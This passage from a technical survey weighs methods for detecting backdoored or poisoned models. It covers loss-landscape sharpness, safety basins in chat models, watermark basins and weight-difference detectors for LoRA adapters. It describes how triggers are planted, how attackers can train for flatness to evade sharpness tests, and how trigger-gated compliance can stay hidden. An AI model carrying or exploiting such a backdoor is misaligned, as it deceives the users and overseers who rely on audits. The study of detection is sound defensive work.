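In small networks trained to read handwritten digits, these changes accounted for at most 7% of the dimensions available in the second and third hidden layers. When Lanzillotta and Hofmann included other single-layer changes that preserve the outputs, at least over a limited distance, the share rose to between 16% and 64%. They did not study backdoors, and their networks were tiny, but the construction shows that clean data can leave much of a network's behaviour undetermined. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models,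 also cautions that the absence of a barrier between two models does not guarantee that they use the same mechanisms.

### Why fine-tuning can leave a cue in place

The same problem arises when a defender tries to repair a model with clean data. Lubana and colleagues took classifiers trained with the cue and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on images without it. With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned model usually remained linearly connected to the original on images with the cue, and it still relied on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the model stopped relying on it.

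With a small learning rate, a barrier appeared only when the cue had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. Those models had learned nothing useful about the photographs, so they had to learn a new method to do the task at all.

The linear model shows why clean data may not be enough. Suppose its weights start at (0, 1), where x₂ is the cue, and every fine-tuning example omits the cue, so x₂ = 0. Training raises w₁ to 1 but never changes w₂, because w₂ is always multiplied by zero. The resulting model, with weights (1, 1), is correct on every clean example. But if the cue returns and points to the wrong answer, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, it cancels the correct evidence and the output is 0. In deep networks, features share weights, so training on clean data can change the response to the cue indirectly, but it still doesn't directly train the network to ignore the cue.

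Large learning rates can force a change, but Lubana and colleagues note that they also distort the useful features the model learned earlier, so the defender needs almost as much clean data as for training from scratch. With only 2,500 clean images, a large learning rate often left the model with poor accuracy on images without the cue.

### Training a model to leave its basin

Connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT), the repair method that Lubana and colleagues propose, deliberately creates a barrier between the repaired model and the original. It minimises the sum of three terms:

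L(CBFT) = L(clean) + L(barrier) + L(invariance) / K,

where K is the number of classes.

- L(clean) is the ordinary classification loss on images without the cue.
- L(barrier) is the average of |1 − L(θ(t))|, where θ(t) is a random mixture of the current and original models and the loss is measured on images with the cue. It pushes the loss along the path towards 1, which stops the barrier from growing without limit.
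- L(invariance) compares images with and without the cue. For each class, it takes the squared distance between their average representations in the network's last hidden layer, so that the model learns to treat them alike.

In the main comparison, each method received 2,500 clean images. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where 70% of the original training images contained the cue. A model that ignores the cue should score similarly in the first three columns and about 10%, the rate for guessing, in the last.

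| Repair method | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Correct cue, random photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.8 | 98.6 | 27.7 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 74.9 | 98.8 | 16.3 | 91.1 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 70.9 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 65.8 |
| CBFT | 73.2 | 69.2 | 72.3 | 8.6 |
| CBFT without the barrier term | 75.9 | 90.0 | 72.1 | 18.6 |
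| CBFT without the invariance term | 72.9 | 65.2 | 71.3 | 8.3 |

Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than CBFT on images without the cue, so a defender who checked only clean accuracy would have chosen it. But it was the worse repair, because with a medium learning rate the model still followed the cue on 78.6% of random photographs.

CBFT was less complete in removing dependence on the cue on CIFAR-100. It scored 38.5% without the cue, 66.7% with it and 21.2% when only the cue was correct, against 1% for guessing. These figures show that the model still depended on the cue, although the paper describes its repaired models as completely invariant to it. The barrier term accounted for much of the reduction in dependence, since without it the model scored 88.9% when only the cue was correct.

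The Dominoes results show that a barrier does not guarantee the right repair. Without the invariance term, the model's accuracy was 74.6% with no cue but only 28.2% with the correct cue, because it had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated. The required barrier was present, but the model still depended on the cue. In a recovery check, a barrier between the compromised and repaired models could likewise mean that the behaviour changed rather than disappeared.

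CBFT also needs data that contain the cue, which in these experiments came from the original training set. A defender facing a backdoor would need the poisoned training data or examples of the trigger, and a publisher that receives only the weights has neither. The method is easier to apply to unlearning, where the forget set provides the necessary data, and researchers have since tried it there.

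### Separate basins without tampering

The planted cues were artificial, and the two models in each pair had seen different data. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in text classifiers that nobody had tried to make different. All the models started from the same checkpoint of the language model BERT. Models for the same task differed only in the order of the training data and, for most tasks, in the random starting weights of the output layer.

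In one task, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first. Many models take a shortcut and answer yes when the sentences share the same words. This shortcut fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The dog was scared by the cat", because the words overlap but the second sentence does not follow. Juneja and colleagues used a diagnostic set of such pairs, for which the correct answer is always no.

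They measured the barrier on ordinary validation data, without the diagnostic pairs. For each pair of models, they tested mixtures at intervals of one tenth and calculated the convexity gap, the largest barrier above the line on any segment of the path. This detects a local hump that the barrier between the two endpoints might miss. They then clustered models with small gaps between them.

The 100 models formed two clusters with almost the same average accuracy on ordinary data, 84.4% and 83.9%. On the diagnostic pairs, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. Barriers on ordinary data therefore separated models that behaved differently on unusual inputs, which is the most encouraging result for detecting hidden behaviour from clean data.

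The prediction was far from exact. The best model in the smaller cluster scored about 16% on the diagnostic pairs, and scores in the larger cluster varied enough that some of its models may well have done no better. Even the larger cluster's average was below the 50% expected from guessing, so most of its models were also misled by the overlap. Juneja and colleagues found that the larger cluster tended to use a different shortcut, based on shared grammatical phrases. The clusters therefore differed in which shortcuts they favoured, not in whether their models were sound.

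The other tasks gave weaker or less convenient results:

- On judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the clusters' average scores on a diagnostic set were 43.6 and 42.4. Ordinary validation performance was more closely related to the convexity gap than diagnostic performance was.
- On judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models lay outside the main cluster, and it generalised better than all the others.

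The clustering also depended on the base model and training method. Models fine-tuned from RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear clusters on the sentence-pair task. Training the output layer before the rest of the network greatly reduced the clustering in BERT. Weight distance produced clusters about as predictive as those from the convexity gap, and Juneja and colleagues leave open the possibility that distance is the more fundamental property.

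These experiments make a barrier harder for the publisher to interpret. Random choices in training put 12 of 100 untampered models outside the main basin. A barrier between the supplier's model and an honest fine-tune might therefore reflect a real difference in behaviour that poisoning did not cause.

### The test data decide what a barrier can reveal

Juneja and colleagues also compared straight and curved paths between models from different clusters, and whether they found a barrier depended on both the path and the data. Along the straight paths, the loss peaked on ordinary data, with no matching peak on the diagnostic pairs. When they fitted curves that kept the ordinary loss nearly constant, peaks appeared in the diagnostic loss.

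Zhao and colleagues found the same dependence in adversarially trained models, which learn from images altered to cause mistakes. They fitted curves between pairs of VGG classifiers using the standard loss on CIFAR-10. At nine points along each curve, they altered the images to increase the model's error as much as possible, changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. The loss on these altered images is called the robustness loss.

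The barrier between a regular model and an adversarially trained one appeared only in this robustness loss. A user who tested the models along the path only on ordinary images would have found them equally good and missed that some were easy to attack.

This barrier alone does not show that the endpoints differ. Zhao and colleagues also found one between two adversarially trained models that both resisted the attack. They had fitted the curve without regard to robustness, so it passed through models that were not robust. When they refitted the curves on attacked images, the barrier disappeared between two models of the same kind but remained between a regular and an adversarially trained model. A barrier is stronger evidence that the endpoints differ if it remains after a search for a better path on the relevant data.

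Zhao and colleagues could measure robustness loss because they could calculate the harmful changes from each model. The publisher cannot do the same for a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

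## Can the shape of the loss landscape reveal a poisoned model?

Published measurements do not support a reliable test for poisoned models that uses only clean data. Some experiments find that backdoored models lie at much sharper points of the loss landscape than clean ones, while others on the same dataset and architecture find that most do not. Landscape tests work much better when the tester has data, or a secret key, that brings out the hidden behaviour.

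### A detector step by step

The publisher could build a basin-based detector as follows:

1. Choose a dataset and a score. Without the trigger, the publisher has to use clean geography questions and the ordinary loss.
2. Move the suspect model's weights, either by adding random changes of different sizes or by mixing them with the weights of the base model or an honest fine-tune.
3. Measure the loss after each move, and summarise the results as a barrier height, a basin width or a sharpness.
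4. Repeat the measurements on several fine-tunes known to be clean, and flag the suspect if its result falls outside their range.

Because the detector lacks the trigger at step 1, it can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor affects the answers to clean questions, either in the suspect model itself or in its altered copies. Adding more clean models at step 4 makes the threshold more accurate but gives the publisher no information about triggered inputs.

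Near a low point of the loss, a small change of weights δ has roughly this effect:

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves in every direction. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. A large eigenvalue marks a sharp direction, in which a small step raises the loss a lot, and an eigenvalue near zero marks a flat one.

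Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* that a stealthy backdoor must lie mainly in the flat directions of the clean loss. A backdoor in the sharp directions would damage the model's clean predictions, and ordinary testing would probably catch it. If they are right, the clean loss landscape is least informative in the directions where the backdoor mainly lies.

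Their own method also perturbs the weights, but it tests inputs as they arrive. It makes many slightly altered copies of the model and measures each copy's loss on trusted examples and on the new input, using the original model's answer to that input as the label. If the new input relies on the same weights as the trusted examples, the losses on both should rise and fall together across the copies. An input containing the trigger relies partly on other weights, so the correlation is weaker.

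On *BackdoorBench* (2024), a standard collection of backdoor attacks and defences, the method's average effectiveness rating across seven attacks and four datasets was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it ranked a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one at least 98% of the time. But the method can examine a trigger only after somebody has used it, so the publisher could use it to monitor the model after adopting it, but not to inspect the model beforehand.

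### The case for sharpness

Planting a backdoor might still change the clean landscape as a side effect. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* that it does, because a backdoored model has to fit both clean and poisoned data. They measure sharpness mainly by the spectral norm of the Hessian, which they take to be its largest eigenvalue.

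Karim and colleagues trained PreActResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the data for the backdoored models. They tracked the largest eigenvalue during training for a clean model and four attacks. The models differed little at first, but a wide gap had opened by about epoch 100, when the backdoored models had high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate (ASR). The table gives the final values for the clean model and four backdoored ones, and the values after the paper's own repair method.

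| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Largest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.21 | 20.1 | – |
| BadNets (a small patch as trigger) | 92.96 | 573.8 | 2.8 |
| Blend (a faint overlaid image) | 94.11 | 715.5 | 2.4 |
| TrojanNet | 89.57 | 616.3 | 2.7 |
| Dynamic (a trigger that varies with the input) | 92.52 | 564.2 | 1.2 |

Across eight attacks, the backdoored models' values ranged from 514 to 718, or about 26 to 36 times the clean model's. Poor training does not easily explain the gap, because the Blend model had one of the highest values despite being almost as accurate as the clean one.

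Karim and colleagues also offer a theorem. They assume that the gradient of the loss changes at a rate of at most L_c on clean samples and L_b on poisoned ones, and conclude that the limit for the backdoored model's overall loss is L_b, which is larger than L_c. But these are upper limits on sharpness, so a higher one allows a sharper minimum without requiring it. The theorem also covers the overall loss, which includes poisoned samples, whereas the publisher can measure only the clean loss.

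The same ambiguity affects the experiments. The paper describes the minima as sharper with respect to clean data, but says the loss was computed on "the training samples", which for a backdoored model would normally include the poisoned ones. *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023), which makes a very similar argument, specifies that clean training samples were used. A publisher without the trigger could not reproduce the later paper's eigenvalues if triggered images contributed to them.

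### Measurements that disagree

*BackdoorBench* measured sharpness separately on clean and poisoned images, using the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate, and calculated the Hessian from 1,024 images. On clean data, most backdoored models were at relatively flat points. The exception was the model attacked with WaNet, which warps images slightly. Its Hessian had a largest eigenvalue of 176.2, which is still about a third of the lowest value Karim and colleagues report for a backdoored model.

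On poisoned images, the shape of the landscape depended on the attack. For several attacks that use the same trigger on every image, the landscape was even flatter than on clean images. For several whose trigger varies from image to image, it could be very sharp. It was also sharp for BadNets, although that attack uses a fixed trigger. So even a defender who had the trigger would not know whether to look for a flat or a sharp landscape.

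The two studies also disagree about whether repair flattens the loss landscape. Karim and colleagues report that pruning a BadNets model with a method called ANP lowered its largest eigenvalue from 573.8 to 8.4. *BackdoorBench* found that the landscape became sharper after ANP, on both clean and poisoned data. It adds that the measurement on poisoned data is meaningless for a repaired model, because the model is no longer at a minimum of the poisoned loss.

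*CLIBE* (2024), a detector for text classifiers, relies on the opposite difference in sharpness. It perturbs a model's weights and examines how confidently the perturbed model predicts a possible target label. Perturbed backdoored models were flatter than perturbed clean ones, with much smaller Hessian eigenvalues. This does not directly contradict the image results, because the flatness was measured after a deliberate change to the weights and for the attacker's label. But it shows that backdoored models are not always sharper.

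Some of the disagreement may come from the scale of the measurements. If one experimenter adds up the loss over the dataset and another averages it, their eigenvalues will differ by a factor equal to the number of examples. Weight symmetries can change the result as well. Take the toy network from earlier, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and suppose the loss is half the squared error on an input of 1 whose correct output is also 1. At any weights with w₁w₂ = 1, the largest eigenvalue is

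λ = w₁² + w₂².

This gives 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the second network is about 50 times sharper than the first, even though the two are equivalent. A supplier could therefore change a model's raw sharpness score without changing its behaviour.

### False alarms and informed attackers

A usable detector needs a known false-positive rate, the share of clean models it wrongly flags. The main comparison in Karim and colleagues uses only one clean model, which is too few to estimate this rate. Neither it nor the sharpness analysis in *BackdoorBench* reports the rate for clean models trained with different recipes. This is a serious gap because the publisher doesn't know the supplier's learning rate, batch size or length of training, all of which can affect sharpness. If a detector flagged none of 300 varied clean models, the publisher could be 95% confident that its false-positive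 rate was below 1%.

An attacker can also train for flatness. The repair method of Karim and colleagues fine-tunes a model on clean data while penalising an estimate of its curvature, and it made the backdoored models flatter than the clean model had been. A supplier could use a similar penalty while planting a backdoor. Karim and colleagues tested an attacker of this kind, who knew about the defence, using BadNets:

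| Strength of the attacker's penalty | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92.96 |
| 0.05 | 95.87 | 92.52 |
| 0.1 | 87.74 | 92.26 |
| 0.5 | 76.04 | 91.68 |

The paper used this test to check whether its repair would still work, and it did, lowering the attack success rate to 7% or less. The result is less reassuring for detection, because before the repair the attacker kept a backdoor that worked on three quarters of triggered images while losing 1.3 points of clean accuracy. The table doesn't give the sharpness of these models, so it's unclear how many of them a sharpness test would have missed.

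### Safety basins in chat models

For language models, most of the landscape evidence concerns refusals. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied four open chat models trained to refuse harmful requests: LLaMA2, LLaMA3, Mistral and Vicuna. They moved each model's weights in random directions, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Then they gave the altered models 80 harmful requests and measured the share they answered. The paper calls this the attack success rate, but "harmful compliance rate" is clearer here because no trigger is involved.

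Compliance stayed low for small changes and then jumped, almost like a step. Peng and colleagues call the region before the jump a safety basin. *AsFT* (2025) defines it as the set of bounded moves (α, β) for which

S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ S_threshold,

where S is the compliance rate and d₁ and d₂ are random directions. This is a neighbourhood of one model measured by a safety score, whereas the basins in the previous sections contained many models joined by low-loss lines.

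Peng and colleagues summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE. It is the average of 100 − S over random changes of up to half of each layer's size, excluding models that answer every harmful request. LLaMA2 scored 85.32. The score depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a user's message. Removing it from one version of Mistral lowered VISAGE from 74.11 to 20.78 without changing any of the original weights. An auditor who tested a model with a different system prompt from the clean comparison models could mistake the resulting difference in score for tampering.

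The scoring can also be misleading. Peng and colleagues counted refusals by searching for keywords. When they gave LLaMA2's untuned base model the chat model's prompt format, it often just repeated the system prompt, and the search counted this as a refusal.

Harmful fine-tuning had a dramatic effect. They trained the chat models for five epochs on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples and then tested them on 520 harmful requests:

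| Model | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The researchers saved LLaMA2 after each epoch of training on the 100 harmful examples and plotted its position on the landscape. Each epoch moved the model farther from its starting point, until it left the safety basin. When they added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the model stayed in the basin and its compliance rate was still 0.2%.

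### Basins for other abilities

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found similar basins for safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They disagree with Peng and colleagues, who found that general ability declined gradually and concluded that only safety had the basin shape. Chen and colleagues also found that basins were larger and clearer in larger models. For one model with 7 billion weights, they established with 99% confidence that perturbing the weights by a given amount left the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of random directions.

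Part of this flatness comes from scoring each answer as a pass or a fail, which lets the model become less sure of an answer without affecting the score. When Chen and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead, the landscape was smooth and the basins mostly disappeared. They argue that pass/fail scoring is not the whole explanation, because the wording of answers often changed inside a basin while the final result stayed correct. Still, an auditor looking for the edge of a basin needs to use the same kind of score for every model.

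A search for the worst direction of movement found one in which a short step destroyed all the abilities tested. Fine-tuning usually fell between this extreme and a random direction. Along the path to an official fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, the landscape resembled that of a random direction. After one epoch on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, the safety basin was narrower. Ten training steps on harmful examples made safety collapse, while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

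Damage to safety doesn't prove bad intent. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one epoch of fine-tuning on the benign Alpaca dataset raised Llama2-7B's rate of harmful responses from 5.5% to 31.8%. An honest supplier could therefore return a model that fails a safety-basin test.

### Why a backdoor can stay inside a safety basin

A safety score reveals lost refusals because it is measured on the requests where the behaviour has changed. If a model now answers 95% of ordinary harmful requests, a direct test is enough to show it, without a trigger or a landscape. A backdoored chat model might refuse nearly all of those requests and comply only when the trigger is present. Its landscape could then have the usual low floor and step-like edge on requests without the trigger, but look very different on requests with it.

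The experiment with mixed data suggests how an attacker could arrange this. Safe examples kept LLaMA2 in its basin even though half the training examples were harmful. An attacker could add a trigger to the harmful examples and leave the safe ones plain, which would teach the model to keep refusing in ordinary use. Peng and colleagues did not test triggers, so their results do not show how a backdoored model's basin would look. However, nothing in them implies it would be smaller.

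Random perturbations are also a poor way to search for a planted change. Peng and colleagues note that two random directions in a space of n dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of √(2/(πn)), which is about 0.00001 for a model with 7 billion weights. A random direction is therefore almost perpendicular to the attacker's. Averaging over a few of them, as VISAGE does, will mostly measure the model's general resistance to noise.

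The backdoor in the publisher's geography model makes it agree with a user's mistake. A refusal score would not detect that behaviour even if the auditor happened to include "Quartz ledger:" in the test.

### Watermark basins

The strongest evidence that training moves a model to a recognisable position in weight space comes from research on a different problem, distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, sometimes without permission from the teacher's owner. The owner can watermark the teacher's text by using a secret key to influence the teacher's choice of words. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on such text move in a direction specific to the key.

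To isolate this direction, they trained two students from the same starting weights, with the same teacher, prompts and settings. Only one saw watermarked text. Let Δ_total be its change in weights and Δ_task the other student's. The part due to the watermark is

Δ_wm = Δ_total − (Δ_total · Δ_task / ‖Δ_task‖²) Δ_task.

The formula removes the movement that both students share. Chang and colleagues then moved the watermarked student's weights and tested how well a detector still recognised the key. A small step along Δ_wm erased the signal, but much larger steps along Δ_task did not. The researchers call the region where the signal survives a watermark basin. Its boundary depends on how detectable the key is, not on the model's loss.

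The practical test needs only text from the suspect model:

1. The tester collects the suspect's answers to a set of prompts, and collects the teacher's answers under the real key and 999 decoy keys.
2. For each collection, the tester calculates how a small, fixed probe model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely.
3. The tester removes the 100 main directions in which the results for ordinary clean models vary, since these reflect the task and general features of language.
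4. The tester compares what remains for the suspect with what remains for each key, using cosine similarity, and ranks the real key among the decoys.

The p-value is the share of the 1,000 keys, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real key. If the suspect model never learned from the watermarked text, the real key should be equally likely to have any rank.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students, spread over 24 models, for each of three watermark settings. The watermark's choice of the next word depends on the previous one, two or three tokens, according to the setting. The table compares their method with an earlier one that counts the tokens the watermark favours.

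| Preceding tokens used | Watermark basin, 5% false positives | Watermark basin, 0.1% | Token counting, 5% | Token counting, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 79% | 71% | 29% |
| 2 | 86% | 66% | 52% | 12% |
| 3 | 80% | 45% | 20% | 1.3% |

They also measured false positives on 43 clean models at three sampling temperatures. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of clean cases, but the worst key flagged 23% to 26%. The guarantee holds on average over randomly chosen keys, so an owner with an unlucky key could accuse far more innocent developers than the nominal rate suggests. Some of this spread comes from the small number of clean cases, since chance alone could have given the worst key a false positive rate of about 13.5%.

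With the three-token watermark and a 1% false-positive rate, the method did no better than chance when at most 10% of the training text was watermarked, but it caught over 90% of student models when 75% was watermarked. Students trained on mathematics were hard to recognise from their answers about code. Further training on general reasoning text also made the watermark hard to detect from a student's text, although a detector with access to the weights and the original training text could usually still find it. Chang and colleagues therefore warn that a low score does not show that a model is clean.

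The owner of a watermark has two advantages over the publisher. First, the owner can use the key to generate as much watermarked text as the test needs, so the tester knows which direction to look for. Second, the decoy keys come from the same random process as the real one, so their scores show how high an irrelevant key would score. A defender against poisoning knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it causes, so cannot produce equivalent reference text.

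Trying every possible trigger would take too much computing time and produce too many false matches. Preparing the reference for one key took about 27 minutes on one graphics processor. If each candidate trigger took as long, testing a vocabulary of 50,000 single tokens would take about 22,500 processor-hours. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a clean model would match about 50 of those tokens by chance. Testing two-token triggers would multiply both figures by 50,000.

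## Can the change in weights reveal a poisoned model?

Tests that compare a suspect model's weights with the base model's have found many planted backdoors, but mostly when the tester knew what kind of backdoor to look for or had poisoned models to learn from. The structure of the weight change is more informative than its size, which is a poor guide to whether a model has been poisoned.

### The size of the change

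The simplest test is to measure the weight distance between the base model and the suspect, and flag the suspect if it has moved farther than honest fine-tunes do. The trouble is that this distance mostly reflects the training recipe. In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. After N steps,

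θ_N − θ₀ = −η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N),

so the distance from the base is at most

‖θ_N − θ₀‖ ≤ η(‖g₁‖ + ‖g₂‖ + … + ‖g_N‖).

If the gradients stay about the same size, doubling the learning rate or the number of steps doubles this limit. A larger dataset also means more steps per pass. Poisoned examples that make up 4% of the data will usually contribute only a small part of the total change in weights, so ordinary differences between suppliers can easily hide their effect.

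Update distance has a longer history in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send their changes to a central server. The server can discard changes that lie far from the rest, or shrink unusually large ones. It has an advantage over the publisher because it receives many changes to the same model at once. However, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) cites work in which poisoning less than 10% of the data, spread across honest participants, gave an attack success rate (ASR) above 85% and escaped existing defences.

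LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common kind of adapter, with two small trainable matrices beside each weight matrix it adapts. As Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, explain, a layer with original weights W₀ and input x then computes

W₀x + BAx.

If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and the rank is 16, B is 1,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 1,000. Training then adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Suppliers can share A and B as a separate file. The change in weights is BA, so a tester can measure its size as usual.

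Lelle trained adapters that help the language model Qwen 2.5 recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with instructions placed in its input. In the poisoned adapters, a phrase citing a technical standard made the model label an attack as harmless. For each of the 196 adapted matrices, Lelle computed the length of the change, adjusted for the size of the matrix. The most useful measure on the smaller of two Qwen models was the standard deviation of these lengths, given here in units of 0.00001:

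| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.00 |
| 7 billion weights | 5.78–6.32 | 5.73–6.42 | 0.65 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the larger model, the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the data, affected the measure more than poisoning did. None of the 19 measures Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70.

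Even on the smaller model, the threshold did not work across adapter ranks. It was set on rank-16 adapters and missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. The main comparison also included only four clean adapters. Even if Lelle had fixed the threshold in advance, zero false alarms among four adapters would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-positive rate of up to 53%.

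On a third base model, Llama 3.2 1B, the same measure fell to 0.56, but the average length of the weight change perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A measure unrelated to poisoning would separate two groups of three perfectly one time in ten, and Lelle compared several measures, so this result could be due to chance.

The size of the weight change was little better at detecting a different kind of tampering. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests, without a secret trigger, in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. The size of the change distinguished harmful from harmless fine-tunes with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.74, depending on the comparison.

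### Detectors trained on poisoned adapters

A second approach is to train a classifier to distinguish clean adapters from poisoned ones. Sun and colleagues built a collection of 13,300 adapters and trained a classifier directly on their weights. It was nearly 100% accurate in most of their tests, including some on types of attack absent from its training.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used only 20 numbers per adapter. Most come from the singular value decomposition, which splits a change in weights ΔW into a sum of simple parts:

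ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, and writes to one direction in its output, uᵢ. The singular value σᵢ gives its strength, and the strongest part comes first. A backdoor is often a simple rule linking a trigger to a response, so it might concentrate the change in a few parts. One measure of concentration is the largest singular value's share of the total:

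E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

The experimenters calculated this share and four other statistics, including the size of the change, for each of four attention matrices in one layer. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier correctly labelled all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones in its test. With only 50 clean test adapters per family, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

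On its own, size was among the weakest of the statistics, with an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.75 to 0.83 for concentration. Lelle found the reverse on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where size worked and concentration was close to guessing. The choice of clean adapters may explain part of the disagreement. Lelle trained all of them for one task with one recipe, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used eight datasets, so size probably varied much more among their clean adapters. This difference does not explain why concentration failed in Lelle's experiment.

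Trained classifiers may also learn features specific to the collection of models they were trained on. Bao and colleagues applied the PEFTGuard method to their harmful fine-tunes and got an AUROC of 0.15 to 0.43, so it usually ranked harmful models as less suspicious than harmless ones. The method was built to detect models with triggers, which these lacked, but the publisher would not know in advance what kind of tampering to expect. Khilar quotes a similar warning from TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

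### Watching inputs along the directions of change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the singular value decomposition to check inputs while a model is running. Their reasoning starts from an extreme case. If training uses the same layer input a at every step, each step changes the layer's weights by some column of numbers times aᵀ. The total change is then a single part, with aᵀ on the right. A trigger that recurs in many training examples might similarly leave a few strong directions. The method works as follows:

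1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's for two matrices, the ones that write the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block.
2. Decompose each difference and keep the 20 output directions with the largest singular values, or 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations of any token, meaning the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer.
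4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the method falsely flags the next one is at most about 2t/n, where t is the number of directions. That input has a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum. Zhong and Raghunathan ignore the last three layers, so a model with 32 layers has 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, and the limit after 45,000 inputs is about 5.2%. The measured false-positive rates were all below 1%, probably because an unusual input tends to set a new minimum or maximum in many directions at once.

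Zhong and Raghunathan tested language models whose backdoors made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, which covered LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered inputs by the end of the model's answer. In the ninth, a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 67%. They blame trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations and so widened the recorded ranges. They describe a repeat with rarer triggers as much better, but the share flagged by the end of the answer rose only to 70%. The share flagged before the model began to answer rose more, from 27% to 53%.

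The method also flagged 36% to 95% of questions about the removed topics in three unlearned models. In one of them, adjusting the activations along the directions it found restored 77% of the original performance on a test of hazardous biology, so the weights still held much of that knowledge.

Zhong and Raghunathan state three main limits: the method needs the base model, an informed attacker could evade it, and an audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations it uses. When Bao and colleagues adapted the decomposition to judge whole models instead of inputs, its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66 on their harmful fine-tunes.

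### Turning the change into words

To find a backdoor before anyone uses it, a tester can ask which words the change affects most. Khilar measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78. They mostly reflected the base model. Khilar therefore converts each token's score into a standard score:

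z = (score in the suspect − average score in clean fine-tunes) / standard deviation in clean fine-tunes.

The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A related detector in the same paper flagged two of six clean models when their training recipe differed from the comparison models' recipe, but flagged none after Khilar rescaled every change to the same typical size. The models had at most about a billion weights, and some attackers who knew the method could defeat it.

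Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looks for the backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. The setting resembles the publisher's, but the team that ordered the model also has a short brief of the changes it asked the supplier to make. Bulut used Gemma 3 270M, a model with 270 million weights, to write code that makes web requests. When a prompt contained a secret project name, a backdoored model wrote code that sent the request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". The backdoor worked on at least 95% of triggered prompts in 47 of the 48 models trained to have it, and Bulut excluded the other one.

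A script summarises the change in weights on one page, which has two tables of 40 rows:

- The first table comes from the strongest output directions of the change in every layer. The script multiplies each direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, then lists the tokens that stand out.
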